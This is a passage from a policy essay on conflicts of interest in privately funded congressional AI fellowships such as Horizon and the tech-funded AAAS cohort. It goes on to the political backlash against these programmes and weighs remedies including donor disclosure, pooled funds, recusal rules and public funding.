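AAAS's ordinary fellowship is the easiest to defend, because it covers so many disciplines that no donor could use it to put one subject on Congress's agenda. Its AI programme is harder to defend. In December 2023, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that large technology companies were helping to pay for congressional AI staff through AAAS. According to an extract from the article on belfry.rip, a discussion site, there were six fellows, with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.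 Congress was then deciding whether to regulate all five companies. This is clearly a worse conflict of interest than at Horizon, whose best-known donor has a stake in one AI company and has promised to give away the proceeds.

Venkatasubramanian saw the same "playbook" in Eric Schmidt's Washington network. Schmidt has invested in AI companies, so his case involves a financial interest as well as a single donor's agenda.

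A privately funded fellow can end up working on rules that large technology companies dislike. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow, wanted to work on consumer protection but instead joined the Speaker's office and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets, according to Roll Call.

Companies can reach congressional staff without funding fellowships. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin in 2026 to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. The companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and the guests included staff for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. A trip of a few days involves less contact with an office than a year-long fellowship there, but these aides already held permanent jobs and worked for members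 who were shaping AI legislation.

The democratic objection to Horizon therefore also applies to the companies' AAAS cohort and the Austin trip. Horizon is still unusual because one couple has supplied so much of its money and has a well-developed view of which dangers matter most.

### Political backlash

Even a donor who finds all four objections weak should care how many people believe them. Fellows are useful only while offices are willing to host them, and a policy can fail because of who seems to be behind it.

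#### Attacks from the right

The 2023 critics mostly feared that Horizon would serve AI companies or neglect civil rights, while conservative outlets objected on other grounds. The Daily Caller News Foundation stressed that Moskovitz and Tuna had given overwhelmingly to Democrats. In autumn 2025 the Washington Examiner linked Horizon to export controls on chips and to effective altruism, the movement to do the most good with one's money and career. It highlighted the GAIN AI Act and the fellow in Senator Jim Banks's office. The Examiner later published similar stories, including one in May 2026 about effective altruism's links to a pro-Trump campaign on AI.

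David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, joined the critics in November 2025, blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion effort by what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg 2025, reporting in Fortune). His hostility matters more than a newspaper's because federal agencies answer to the White House. Each agency also decides for itself whether a nonprofit qualifies to lend it staff, so a hostile administration could stop many of these placements without asking Congress.

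Competition between AI companies adds to the danger. Molly White, an independent researcher, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight between the two big AI campaign networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Because Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic, opponents can easily present a Horizon fellow as one of Anthropic's people, even if the fellow has never met anyone who works there.

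#### What the backlash has cost so far

Horizon's best defence is its record with both parties. The Washington Examiner counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices with Horizon fellows, which makes it hard to call the programme a Democratic operation. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, has also recruited fellows. The count does not cover the fellows' own politics, however.

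There is little sign that the bad press has deterred offices from taking fellows. Horizon's 2026 cohort was its largest, most fellows receive several offers, and in 2026 it opened a new programme only for the executive branch. But the mix of offices asking for fellows could have changed without affecting these figures. If cautious members with powerful committee posts stopped taking fellows and eager junior members replaced them, the number of placements would stay the same while their value fell.

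#### Inquiries and rule changes

Congress has shown more interest in nonprofit money generally than in fellowships. On 22 September 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to investigate charities that oppose new data centres, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). They suspected Chinese influence and asked whether donor-advised funds had hidden the source of the money. Their letter was not about Horizon, but most of Horizon's recorded funding came through organisations that offer such funds, so stricter rules on the funds would affect it too.

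A House committee bill would require charities to disclose fiscal sponsorship, in which one nonprofit legally houses another's project, according to CBS News' *Republicans spent years targeting progressive dark money*. New fellowships often start this way because their founders have no legal entity of their own.

Smith and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships in January 2027, when Democrats, whose interests look different, take control of both chambers. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running collection of lawmakers' plans, and its entries for late November concern Google, Nvidia and companies that supply the Department of Homeland Security. A Congress with these interests may accept a fellow whose donor worries about AI but may well object to one who came straight from OpenAI. Horizon could therefore face criticism in the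 same year from the administration over its donors' politics and from Congress over its fellows' former employers.

### Remedies

#### Disclosure

Publishing more information is the easiest remedy, and Horizon could do most of it without a new rule. It could name everyone who supplies more than, say, 5% of its budget, including people who give through intermediaries, and refuse large gifts from anyone who won't agree to be named. It could also list those donors' investments in AI and biotechnology companies and publish its selection criteria. The Senate could add a line to its form for the payer's largest donors.

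Disclosure would answer Skaggs's objection almost completely and Stretton's only in part. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who gained if the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave more exaggerated advice, and listeners didn't discount it enough. A legislative director who learns of a donor's Anthropic shares may also adjust too little for them. Disclosure would also give hostile reporters a list of names, but they have written their stories without one, and a donor named on Horizon's website is less newsworthy than one found in a tax filing.

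#### Pooled funds

Several donors can pay into a common fund whose independent board makes the decisions, with a limit on each donor's share. A 20% limit would have cut Horizon's recorded funding from 2022 to 2024 by about a quarter. Grants from everyone except Good Ventures came to about $18.2 million, so Good Ventures could have given at most $4.6 million instead of $11.8 million. The limit would also be ineffective if Moskovitz and Tuna gave through some of the anonymous accounts, so pooling requires disclosure.

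Pooling money dilutes a donor's agenda only if the donors want different things. The AAAS cohort had five corporate backers, all with reason to want rules acceptable to them. A fund that combined catastrophic-risk donors with civil rights foundations and conservative foundations would be a much more convincing safeguard against donor influence, but it would also be much harder to run.

#### Recusal rules

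A rule barring fellows from matters in which their funders have a financial interest would address conflicts directly. But because almost any law on advanced AI affects Anthropic's value, a strict rule would keep Horizon's AI fellows from the work that offices most want them to do. Horizon's biosecurity fellows would not be affected.

It would make more sense for donors to remove the conflict of interest themselves. If large donors sold their AI shares, or gave them irrevocably to a charity that plays no part in policy, the fellows could work on anything. This would be a considerable sacrifice for some donors, and many critics would respect it more than a promise about future profits.

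Recusal is better suited to conflicts of interest from a fellow's previous job. A fellow who has just left OpenAI could stay off bills that mainly concern OpenAI for a year, which resembles what ethics rules already expect of executive branch employees. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them. That is plausible, but the public can't tell which ones, and a short recusal is a small burden to avoid doubts about a fellow's loyalties.

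#### Public funding

If Congress paid for the fellows itself, there would be no donors with conflicts of interest to disclose or identities to hide, and elected officials would choose which subjects to fund. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, agrees with Zwetsloot that Congress should have this expertise in-house. A year's salaries and stipends for 35 standard Horizon fellows would cost less than the $6 million the House voted in 2019 to revive the Office of Technology Assessment.

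The final spending act did not include that $6 million, which is the main argument against relying on public funding. A publicly funded fellowship would also need protection from whichever party held the majority, perhaps through a board split evenly between the parties, like the one that oversaw the old technology office. Such a board could still neglect a risk that neither party cared about, which would give private donors a fair reason to pay for a few experts of their own.
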